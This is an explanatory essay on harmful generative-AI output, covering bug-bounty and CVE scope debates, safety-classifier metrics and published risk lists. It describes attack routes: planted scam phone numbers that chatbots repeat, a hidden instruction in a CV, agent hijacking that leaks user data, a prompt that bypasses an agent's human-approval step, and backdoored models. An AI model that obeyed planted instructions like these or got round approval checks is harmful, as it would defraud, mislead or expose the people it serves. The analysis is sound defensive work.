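# Harmful output from deployed generative AI as a security and trust-and-safety problem

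## How models come to produce harmful content, and who deals with it

Harmful output is text, images, audio or video from a generative AI model that can injure, deceive or abuse someone, or help a person do so. It ranges from bad medical advice to a faked nude photograph of a classmate. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that builds the model into a product is its deployer. OpenAI is both, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. Within these companies, two professions, computer security and trust and safety, do most of the work of preventing harmful output and dealing with its effects. The professions developed separately and can find different faults in the same bad reply.

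According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), three Israeli security researchers found that scammers had planted false customer service numbers where ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview would pick them up. The scam targeted customers of 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. A traveller who asked a chatbot for an airline's number could be given the number of an unrelated call centre, where a professional-sounding agent charged far more than the official rates. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a similar telephone scam. Marcia Hannon, who was rebooking flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s, rang a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines and signed a form that led to a $4,500 charge, which American Express flagged as suspicious.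 She may have found the number in an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer.

When the researchers approached the brands' security teams, most replied that the matter was not theirs because nobody had breached their internal systems. Google classed misleading AI-generated information as out of scope for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's replies vary from one query to the next. These answers make some sense under normal security practice, since the airlines' servers were intact and a fault that an engineer cannot reproduce is very hard to fix.

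A trust-and-safety team would start with the fraud. It would want to know which rule the reply breaks, how many people have seen one like it, and what the company can take down. Its usual remedy, removing a post and banning the account behind it, is hard to apply here because the offending text is the company's own answer and the scammer may have no account to ban.

### The two professions

Security work starts from an adversary who wants to make a system do what its owner does not allow. It protects confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the system) and availability (the system works when people need it). A vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit to break one of these properties. The standard remedy is a patch, a code change that removes the weakness for everyone who installs it. The profession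 has built routines around patching. Reported flaws are rated by severity so that the worst are handled first. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker about a flaw, allows time for a fix and then publishes.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy, according to the OECD's summary. Those three categories were enough for models that only make predictions. An earlier edition had already added another category, "misuse violations", for models that generate content, according to a Cisco post on the taxonomy. A user who gets a chatbot to write a blackmail letter, for example, has not stolen data or taken down a server, so this kind of misuse had no obvious place in the older categories.

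Trust and safety is the profession that writes and enforces rules on content and conduct. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), a study based on interviews with 47 practitioners, quotes two definitions. One describes the teams at internet companies that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences. The other describes the study of how people abuse the internet to cause harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Trust and safety therefore differs from security in that the abuse often involves no weakness that engineers could patch. A man who sends a stranger two hundred abusive messages, for example, is using the messaging service as its engineers intended.

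The chapters of *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, the curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association, cover the different kinds of work in the profession. A content policy, the written rules on what a system may carry or produce, forbids threats, for example. Software or a user's complaint alerts the team to a threatening post, and a human reviewer may read it in context. The team removes the post or suspends the account. The post's author can appeal, and a second review may restore it. Other staff investigate organised abuse, respond to the police and publish figures on enforcement. Shulruff and Menking stress that most people in the field are not content moderators.

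Trust and safety began with catching spammers and trolls, and for much of its history it responded to users' complaints and legal demands after harm had occurred. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards building safety into product design. An annex to the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) drew lessons for the field from the history of cybersecurity, with generative AI in mind. A third group, known as responsible AI, works at an earlier stage, on training data and the model's own behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) still called responsible AI and trust and safety "often-siloed" fields.

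### Three routes to a harmful reply

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, separates harmful content that models produce unintentionally from content that results from deliberate manipulation. For practical purposes, the second category needs to be split further, because the manipulator may be the user or someone outside the conversation, and the victim differs between the two cases.

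In ordinary use, someone can ask an innocent question and get a false or dangerous answer. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, the two chatbots gave an engineer's private number to people looking for the phone numbers of Spanish pharmacies and shops, and the engineer received at least eight such contacts in three months. Experts were investigating the source of the error, but this kind of mistake can happen without an attacker. It harms both the user, who cannot reach the business, and a bystander who may never have used either product.

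In misuse, the user wants the harmful material. The user may get past safeguards with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent, but often no jailbreak is necessary. Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* describes someone who has a text generator write messages for sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The messages contain nothing explicit, so they may trip no filter, and the harm takes place later on another service. This scenario is not a documented case, but Potapov writes for the Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 companies against online child sexual exploitation, and draws on its members' experience. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* reports a real case, an influence campaign, probably of Russian origin, that OpenAI disrupted in the summer of 2026.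 In both examples, the user is the wrongdoer and the victim is outside the conversation. The exception is a person who asks for ways to hurt themselves, because that person is both the user and the victim.

In the remaining route, a third party uses the model to attack an innocent user. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV, the model follows it, and the recruiter gets a corrupted score. Security writers call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" for cases in which the user types the hostile instruction. The direct kind overlaps with jailbreaking, so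 it is clearer to use "prompt injection" only when the user is the one under attack.

The other means is poisoned data, where the attacker plants false statements and waits for models to repeat them. Examples include the airline phone numbers and the fake local news sites across 14 US states that Johnson (2026) reports on in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*. Researchers say that whoever runs the sites is trying to make chatbots favour certain candidates. This is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that any voter received a slanted answer.

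The line between accidents and attacks is not sharp. The company Podqi asked three chatbots shopping questions about some 151 brands and checked the answers for risky sites, such as imitations of real shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that such sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it and only 9 per cent warned against it. The people behind the sites clearly mean to cheat shoppers, but it is harder to tell whether they also set out to influence chatbots. A deployer who sees only the reply cannot know whether it resulted from an accident or an attack.

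Finding out how a model came to produce harmful content matters because different causes need different remedies. Suspending the account of someone who requested a sextortion script may protect the target, but if an attacker deceived a recruiter, suspending the recruiter's account would punish the person who was deceived. A refusal that hinders a blackmailer can also leave a frightened victim of blackmail without advice.

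### What changes when the system writes the content

Operators of generative products have a weaker claim than social platforms to be merely distributing what users wrote, because their products generate the content and are, as Potapov puts it, "part of the production process". Courts, regulators and insurers already make businesses pay for their chatbots' fabricated answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

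The output also varies. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and most products choose among the likelier ones partly at random, so the same question can produce a sound answer once and a scam number minutes later. This variation explains OpenAI's reply to the Israeli researchers. But a harmful answer that appears once in fifty tries still reaches many people in a product with millions of users. It therefore makes sense to report the rate of harmful answers, as Podqi did, and security teams that expect to reproduce a flaw on demand have to change how they confirm one.

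Much of the content is also private. Trust-and-safety teams have long relied on the audience of a public post to complain, but a chatbot conversation usually has only one reader. A reader who asked for the harmful material won't complain, and a reader deceived by the reply doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Lists of known bad material also help less. Platforms recognise terrorist images and videos by comparing digital fingerprints, and Kelley and colleagues put the industry's shared database at over 2.3 million fingerprints in early 2024, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match.

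Prompt injection also has no complete fix. Security professionals often compare it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because a language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to some passages or by marking others as data. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a fix comparable to parameterised queries, and advises designers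 to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

The difficulty extends beyond prompt injection. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, so no line of code contains the sextortion script or the engineer's phone number. Further training to suppress one reply can alter others.

### What a safety classifier gets wrong

Since developers cannot simply delete the fault, they put checks around the model. A common check is a safety classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request or response breaks the content policy. The policy might, for example, forbid help with threats, fraud and abuse of named people.

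| Request | Breaks the policy? | Classifier flags it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A recipe for lentil soup | No | No |
| 2. A message threatening to publish someone's private photos | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Advice on what to do about such a threat | No | Yes |
| 4. A fake bank notice that asks for a password | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Tips for recognising a fake bank notice | No | Yes |
| 6. A translation of a hotel booking | No | No |
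| 7. A string of insults about a named classmate | Yes | Yes |
| 8. A warm note to a pensioner, from a pretended grandson, asking for card details | Yes | No |
| 9. A plan for a weekend in Zurich | No | No |
| 10. A summary of a news story on phone fraud | No | No |

Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches, here three out of four, or 75 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here three out of five, or 60 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, here two out of six, or 33 per cent. If the product then blocks those two harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, it turns away two people who were trying to protect themselves. A stricter classifier might catch the pretended-grandson request, but it would probably also wrongly flag the news summary.

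The ten-message example overstates the classifier's precision, because real traffic contains far fewer violations. If 40 out of 100,000 messages broke the policy, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 33,320 others, and its precision would drop from 60 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is misleading here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.96 per cent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* argues on legal grounds that the word should be read as precision and recall.

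None of these figures can be taken directly from the system's logs, since someone has to read a sample and decide which items broke the rules. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust-and-safety data scientist, shows how little one can learn from the raw counts. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were mistakes. An outsider could not work out how many, because plenty of people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

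## Deciding which harmful outputs count as security flaws

When someone outside a company reports a harmful reply, staff first have to decide who should handle it. Many software companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and publish a scope, the list of reports they accept. If a report is in scope, an engineer tries to confirm it, and the finder may get money and a promise that the company won't take legal action. If it is out of scope, as the planted airline numbers were at Google, the finder may only be able to use the product's feedback button.

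Most companies start from the security profession's definition of a vulnerability, which harmful text by itself usually doesn't meet. They differ more in what they then do with reports of such text.

### Where four companies draw the line

Red Hat, which sells business software built on open-source code, has the simplest rule. It classes a weakness in an AI system as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It treats harmful content as an "AI safety" issue, not a vulnerability. However, it does count a flaw as a vulnerability, rated Low, if an attacker can use it to corrupt a model through further training so that the model later produces "wrong or malicious data". The same false sentence can therefore point to a vulnerability or a safety issue, depending on whether an attacker tampered with the model.

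Microsoft publishes a "bug bar", a set of tables that its security staff use to sort reports about AI systems. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, is Critical if the user doesn't have to click on anything and Important if they do. The table also has a row for an injection that only lets the attacker "influence or manipulate the generated output", but Microsoft lists no severity for it. The hidden instruction in the job candidate's CV would probably belong in that row.

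Microsoft covers content in another table, with eleven categories that range from chemical and biological weapons to hate speech and "inappropriate language". Staff mark a content report only as in scope or out of scope, after considering how detailed the reply was, how easily people could find the information elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. (The security team cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material and sends people to other channels.) Because there are no severity ratings, a report of a slur and a report of new weapons instructions can carry the same label, and staff can't tell from the label alone which to open first. Microsoft describes this as its approach "at this stage" and invites more reports on societal harm.

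Google borrowed more from trust and safety. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, offered money for "abuse risks" as well as ordinary vulnerabilities. An abuse risk is a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google reasoned that engineers should often protect such a feature against exploitation at scale rather than switch it off. In one of Google's examples, a technique for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews without detection would qualify for a reward, but a report that a particular restaurant has fake reviews would not. By the same reasoning, a report on a method that corrupts many chatbot answers should count for more than a report of one bad answer.

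Those rules excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) in the finder's own session. They covered prompt injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing, and injections into tools whose responses people used to make decisions about victims. Google then moved AI issues into a separate reward programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it for Google in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. They asked finders to report content-based safety concerns through the feedback function inside each product, because it records the model version and the user's context. The safety team needs both to diagnose the behaviour and to plan "long-term, model-wide safety training".

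SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend). An injection presumably still qualifies if it leads to a result Google pays for, such as a change to a victim's data, a leak of sensitive information or lasting manipulation of the victim's AI environment. Google therefore judges an attack much more by its effect on an account or data than by what the model wrote.

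In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It runs alongside the company's older security bounty, and staff can move reports between the two. Much of the programme covers agents, AI products that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. People can report text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak the victim's sensitive information or perform a harmful action, provided the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time.

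That threshold makes sense for the person who has to confirm the report. If a flaw appears once in a hundred tries, an engineer who makes 50 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it. If it appears half the time, the engineer has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it within five attempts. But attackers can succeed with much lower rates. Suppose a thousand agents read a planted web page and one in ten follows the instruction on it. A hundred people would have a hijacked agent, but the report would still fall short of OpenAI's threshold.

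OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme, along with other content-policy bypasses that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. Its examples are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search. A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if it offers a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The last condition excludes many flaws, because developers often have no discrete step they can take to fix them.

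### The same medical reply under three sets of rules

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is fine for back pain. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The reply could come from an innocent question, a jailbreak, or a web page that an attacker planted for the chatbot to find. The table applies the published rules to each case, though the companies have some discretion to decide differently.

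| Cause of the reply | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent question | Content issue without a severity; scope unclear | Out of scope; goes to in-product feedback | Outside the listed categories; unlikely to qualify case by case |
| Jailbreak | Content issue without a severity; scope unclear | Out of scope; goes to in-product feedback | Out of scope |
| Planted web page | Prompt injection with no severity listed, if the page contains an instruction; otherwise a content issue | Probably out of scope unless the attack also affects an account or data | In scope if it hijacks an agent into a harmful action at least half the time; otherwise doubtful |

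For the innocent question, the obvious Microsoft category is "Information Integrity", which covers false or misleading content. But Microsoft limits this category to content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", and nobody intended to deceive the patient. Testing for intent makes sense on a social platform, where a person wrote the post, but no person wrote the model's mistake. The report might fit better under "Self-Harm", which includes content that encourages behaviour likely to cause physical injury, though a finder would have to read past the heading to learn this.

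Suppose a user jailbreaks the model to get the false advice and post it in a patients' forum. Because this user intends to deceive, the report fits "Information Integrity" better than the patient's own report did, even though the patient was in more immediate danger because, unlike the jailbreaker, they didn't know the advice was false. OpenAI would exclude the jailbreak whatever the user planned to do with the text, and Google would send it to the feedback function.

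The planted page is an attack on an innocent person, but its classification under the rules is uncertain. If the page contains a hidden instruction, it fits Microsoft's definition of prompt injection. But the only effect is a manipulated reply, so the report falls in the row without a severity, even though the medical advice could put someone in hospital. If the same instruction also sent the patient's earlier conversations to the attacker, the flaw would be rated Important or Critical.

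Google's older rules might have covered the planted page, because a patient who decides whether to take a pill is arguably a victim affected by a decision based on the tool's response. The results that SecurityWeek lists for the newer programme mostly concern accounts, data and access to services. At OpenAI, coverage depends largely on the product. An agent that orders the ibuprofen has performed a harmful action, but a chatbot that recommends it has only produced text, so the finder would have to rely on the case-by-case rule.

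The attacker may also leave out the instruction and publish a page with the false claim that the two drugs are safe together. A security engineer then has no injected instruction to find, although the attacker's purpose and the patient's injury are the same. The scammers who planted the airline numbers worked in much this way.

### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies to find out how common such exclusions are. A disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what the company will accept. The researchers took the companies from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each company's policy. They collected 168 documents, some little more than an email address, and found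 no reporting channel at the other 96 companies.

Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers labelled a sample of 100 passages separately. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so the study does not cover Google's AI reward programme or OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

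| Class of flaw | Times accepted | Times mentioned | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The percentages are easy to misread. They are shares of the times that a policy took a position on each class, and most companies took none. Prompt injection's 71 per cent represents ten acceptances, and ten is less than 4 per cent of 264. The numbers are also small enough for one company to matter. If one more policy had accepted hallucinations, the share would have doubled. (The paper's summary gives 17 per cent for hallucination, but its own counts give 14.)

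The figure for harmful output is probably too high as well, because Piao and colleagues counted harmful and "insecure" output together. Insecure output usually means text that another program runs or displays without checking it, such as a reply containing code that a web page then executes. Security teams have dealt with such problems for decades and readily accept reports of them, so the share of policies that welcome reports of output that is only abusive or dangerous could be well below 45 per cent.

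A company may act on a report of an AI vulnerability even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no policy on AI vulnerabilities, yet it patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. This fits the pattern in the table, where companies more readily accept a report as a security flaw when it describes damage to a system than when it describes a bad reply.

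Companies also give reasons in their policies for rejecting reports. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven wrote that the "attack" was only expected model behaviour. Five mentioned reproducibility, and four mentioned low risk. Only two argued that a patch was impossible, although this argument is prominent in the public debate.

### The case for leaving harmful output out

Google's security staff have explained why they exclude jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote that the company had received over 140 reports on generative AI products during the year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for Google's other bounties. Ordinary bounty methods evidently worked for the AI flaws that Google had chosen to accept, but Brown and Jaycox thought that jailbreaks were different.

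One reason not to count a jailbreak as a security flaw is that it typically affects only the user's own session. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a vile poem hasn't attacked anyone else's data or account. This is a good argument when the user is merely curious. It is weaker for misuse, because a blackmailer can generate a sextortion script in their own session and then use it to harm someone else. It also doesn't help with the warfarin patient, who is the only person in the session and the one harmed. The argument fails altogether for a planted web page, because the attacker has interfered with another person's session.

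Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that supports not counting harmful outputs as security flaws. Nobody expects the maker of a spelling checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. On this view, generative AI has raised people's expectations about preventing harm but has changed the security flaws little. The comparison works best when a user brings the abusive idea and the model polishes it. It has little bearing on the case of a patient who asked for correct advice and got something dangerous.

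Brown and Jaycox also argue that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, so it needs a way to tell whether two reports describe the same one. If a finder changes a few words and gets past the safeguards again, it isn't clear whether Google should pay twice. Google could keep paying indefinitely without making the model noticeably safer.

But a company can limit what it pays for. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of biosafety questions that the company fixed in advance. The fixed set gives staff a clear test, and requiring universality excludes minor variations. So OpenAI pays for jailbreaks when the possible harm is grave enough and it has defined success narrowly. The endless supply of jailbreaks is a good reason to avoid an open-ended bounty, but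 it doesn't affect whether a particular jailbreak is dangerous.

A harder problem is that harmful outputs have no discrete fix. In an earlier bounty policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI described model safety issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". No line of code contains the warfarin advice, so a queue designed for patches would fill up with reports that the team could not close.

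When a model makes a mistake in answer to an innocent question, the lack of a patch is a strong reason to send the report to the people who train and test the model. The deployer can do more about misuse and planted pages. It can suspend the account of someone who writes sextortion scripts, and it can remove a fraudulent page from the sources that its chatbot searches. Neither step repairs the model, but both are ordinary trust-and-safety work and can protect people the same day. The lack of a patch is therefore a reason to send many of these reports to another team, provided that they reach it.

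### CVE identifiers and the behaviour of models

The same argument arises over CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws. Each entry has a number, so software makers, customers and security researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A hospital's IT department can look up the number, check whether it runs an affected version and install the update. Several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, are authorised to number flaws in their own field.

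OpenAI (2025), one of these organisations, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways round the content policy from its CVE assignments. It generally reserves CVE numbers for software it distributes, so even a conventional flaw on its own servers usually gets none. Customers can't install a patch for ChatGPT, so they could do little with a number. The lack of a CVE number therefore doesn't show that a flaw in an online chatbot was harmless.

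NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes AI models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models should be kept out of the catalogue almost entirely. The company compares a model to a database. When an attacker extracts data by SQL injection, the database has worked as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed on the attacker's query. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile input is likewise doing normal inference, and that the surrounding application should have controlled access or filtered the output.

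NVIDIA proposes that anyone considering a CVE for a model ask whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Nearly every model is open to jailbreaks and hostile inputs, so a CVE for each would mostly restate a known weakness of the technology. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training to misbehave on a hidden trigger, because users could then identify the bad file and stop using it.

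David C's objection that language models cannot keep commands and data apart weakens the comparison with a database, because an application developer may be unable to prevent a prompt injection. If the model's maker attributes the weakness to the application, and the application's maker can't remove it, a customer may find that neither company will record it.

The CVE Program's rules give some support to each side. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly by its impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and partly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The case for including harmful outputs therefore depends largely on whether a content policy is a security policy. Other provisions favour exclusion. Behaviour without a security impact should not normally count as a vulnerability, and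 neither should a way around "inherently imperfect detection". A safety classifier is imperfect detection almost by definition, so a jailbreak that evades one would normally get no CVE number.

However, an organisation is not allowed to refuse a number solely because the product uses AI. The CVE Program also tells organisations to assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available", and to lean towards assigning one when they can't reach a clear decision. This weakens the common claim that a flaw without a patch doesn't belong in the catalogue. The better argument for exclusion is that a harmful reply often has no security impact, or that nobody can distinguish one jailbreak from another well enough to number each.

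Specialists have not agreed on the boundary. The CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" when its AI working group surveyed members on which cases should receive a CVE number. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook, and the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the group's early thinking was that an injection that merely gets past detection would generally not qualify, but one that causes a classic security weakness could.

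Recent entries fit that approach. The GCVE database lists a flaw from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a software package for building agents. A crafted prompt could make an agent run code on its host computer without the human approval the tool was supposed to require. The flaw has a CVE number, and users can fix it by installing version 0.8.5. The warfarin reply has no affected version and no update to install. Even if a planted page caused it, the flaw most likely to get a CVE number would be in the application that read the page, and it could get one only if customers ran that application themselves.

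### The case for letting it in

People who want broader scopes point out that attackers already use these weaknesses, as the scammers with the airline numbers did. Piao and colleagues compared the disclosure policies with about 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, while about 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of them.

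This comparison supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which includes more embarrassing replies than vulnerabilities that a company fixes quietly. Many of the incidents may also have had no attacker. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track trends in content issues and provide a separate way to report them, but they do not argue that these issues belong in bug bounties.

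The same flaw can also affect products from different companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, describes a case from the summer of 2026. Researchers at Adversa AI found an attack that made xAI's agent send a user's name, approximate location and prompts to an outsider. The same attack worked on a mode of Google's Gemini, although its success rate there had fallen sharply by August. The planted airline numbers also turned up in products from OpenAI and Google. If a company files such a finding as private product feedback, other companies may have to discover the flaw themselves. Zafran similarly argues that AI problems take longer to fix after they are discovered because the catalogue lacks identifiers for them.

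Whether a flaw also affects other products matters most for jailbreaks and planted material, because an attacker can try the same method there. A mistake about warfarin may occur in only one model. Other developers might still want to test for it, but a shared list of test questions would serve them better than a vulnerability alert.

Excluding harmful outputs from a disclosure policy can also leave the people who find them unprotected. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce dangerous material usually has to ask for it, which may break the terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18 per cent of the others. Even where a policy has such a clause, it may not cover testing that the policy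 excludes. A researcher who spends weeks on jailbreaks needs this protection far more than a patient who presses a feedback button.

A company can accept reports of harmful output without paying for them. Eight of the 264 companies excluded harmful output from their reward programmes but gave people another address or form for reporting it, usually without payment. Brown and Jaycox note that Google's policy on prohibited uses has exceptions for educational and scientific work, under which researchers can report problems through the feedback buttons. These arrangements address much of the complaint about missing channels, as long as someone reads the reports.

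Being in scope doesn't guarantee an answer either. Adversa AI's finding involved the theft of user data, which would count as a vulnerability under any of the definitions above. According to *Policy Pulse*, xAI acknowledged the report in June 2026 without giving details or a timetable, and had not replied to two further messages when the researchers published eleven weeks later. The researchers believed the flaw could be fixed in the software around the agent, without retraining the model. The bulletin warns that a company will misdirect reports like this one if it sends everything labelled "AI vulnerability" to its model-safety team. To try to avoid this, staff on OpenAI's safety and security bounty programmes sort reports and pass them between the two.

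## Listing the harms, writing the policy and assigning owners

A deployer can prepare for such reports by listing what could go wrong with its product and naming a team to deal with each item. Security teams already keep such a list, called a risk register. Trust-and-safety teams have a content policy, and the harms it forbids amount to a second list. If a company keeps the two lists separate, a risk like the planted airline numbers can be missing from both, because nobody breached a system and no user broke a rule.

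Suppose a health insurer adds a chatbot to its website. Members ask what their plan covers, upload bills and letters, and sometimes ask about their medicines. A single risk list for this product has a row for each way someone could come to harm, with or without an attacker. Each row gives the route to harm, its likelihood, the damage, the control that should prevent it and the team that owns it. The insurer can start from lists that several organisations have published, though each leaves out things the insurer needs.

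### What the published lists cover

The broadest is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). This voluntary guidance from the US standards institute defines twelve risks, including "confabulation" (hallucination), abusive imagery, leaks of personal data, hacking, environmental impacts and untraceable components from suppliers. Another, "Human-AI Configuration", covers people who rely too much on a system or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST measures a risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, so the insurer's list needs one column for probability and one for consequences.

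A footnote in the profile suggests sorting the risks into malfunction, misuse by people and harm to society as a whole. Data privacy appears under all three. A chatbot can disclose a member's diagnosis by mistake or because a thief manipulated it, and the insurer would need different controls to prevent each, so each should have its own row instead of sharing one called "privacy". The insurer should also estimate likelihood itself. Research that NIST cited in 2024 found that chatbots gave little help in planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides, but the models tested are now several generations old.

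OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models. The 2026 edition starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than the task requires. Most of the other entries also concern the software around the model, such as tampered components or requests that run up very large computing bills. Misinformation, in seventh place, is the main entry about the content of the model's output.

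The hazard list from MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, covers content almost exclusively. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the list's twelve categories into three groups. Physical hazards include violent crimes and self-harm, and nonphysical hazards include defamation and hate. The "contextual" group contains sexual content and specialised advice. A deployer may leave these out if they pose no hazard in its product, but a health insurer would almost certainly need to include medical advice.

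| Possible harm | NIST | OWASP | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | Confabulation | Misinformation | Only in part, under specialised advice and defamation |
| Leak of personal data | Data privacy | Sensitive information disclosure | Privacy |
| Hidden instruction in a document | Information security | Prompt injection | No category |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | No entry | Suicide and self-harm |
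| Emotional over-reliance | Human-AI configuration | No entry | No category |

The OWASP and MLCommons lists overlap little. *Hazard reference*, documentation from the software company Akka, matches the MLCommons hazards to the 2025 OWASP list wherever they clearly overlap. Seven of the twelve hazards have no match, including hate, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. A security team that worked only from the OWASP list could address every item and still have no plan for responding to a suicidal member.

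Matching names can also hide gaps. MLCommons has a category for medical advice, but its reviewers judge only whether a reply contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". A reply that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin would pass if it suggested consulting a doctor, while a correct reply without that disclaimer would fail. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice, so the insurer has to write that row itself.

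### How OWASP ranked its ten risks

OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' judgement alone, but for 2026 it also used incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders chose this weighting so that a single noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of people.

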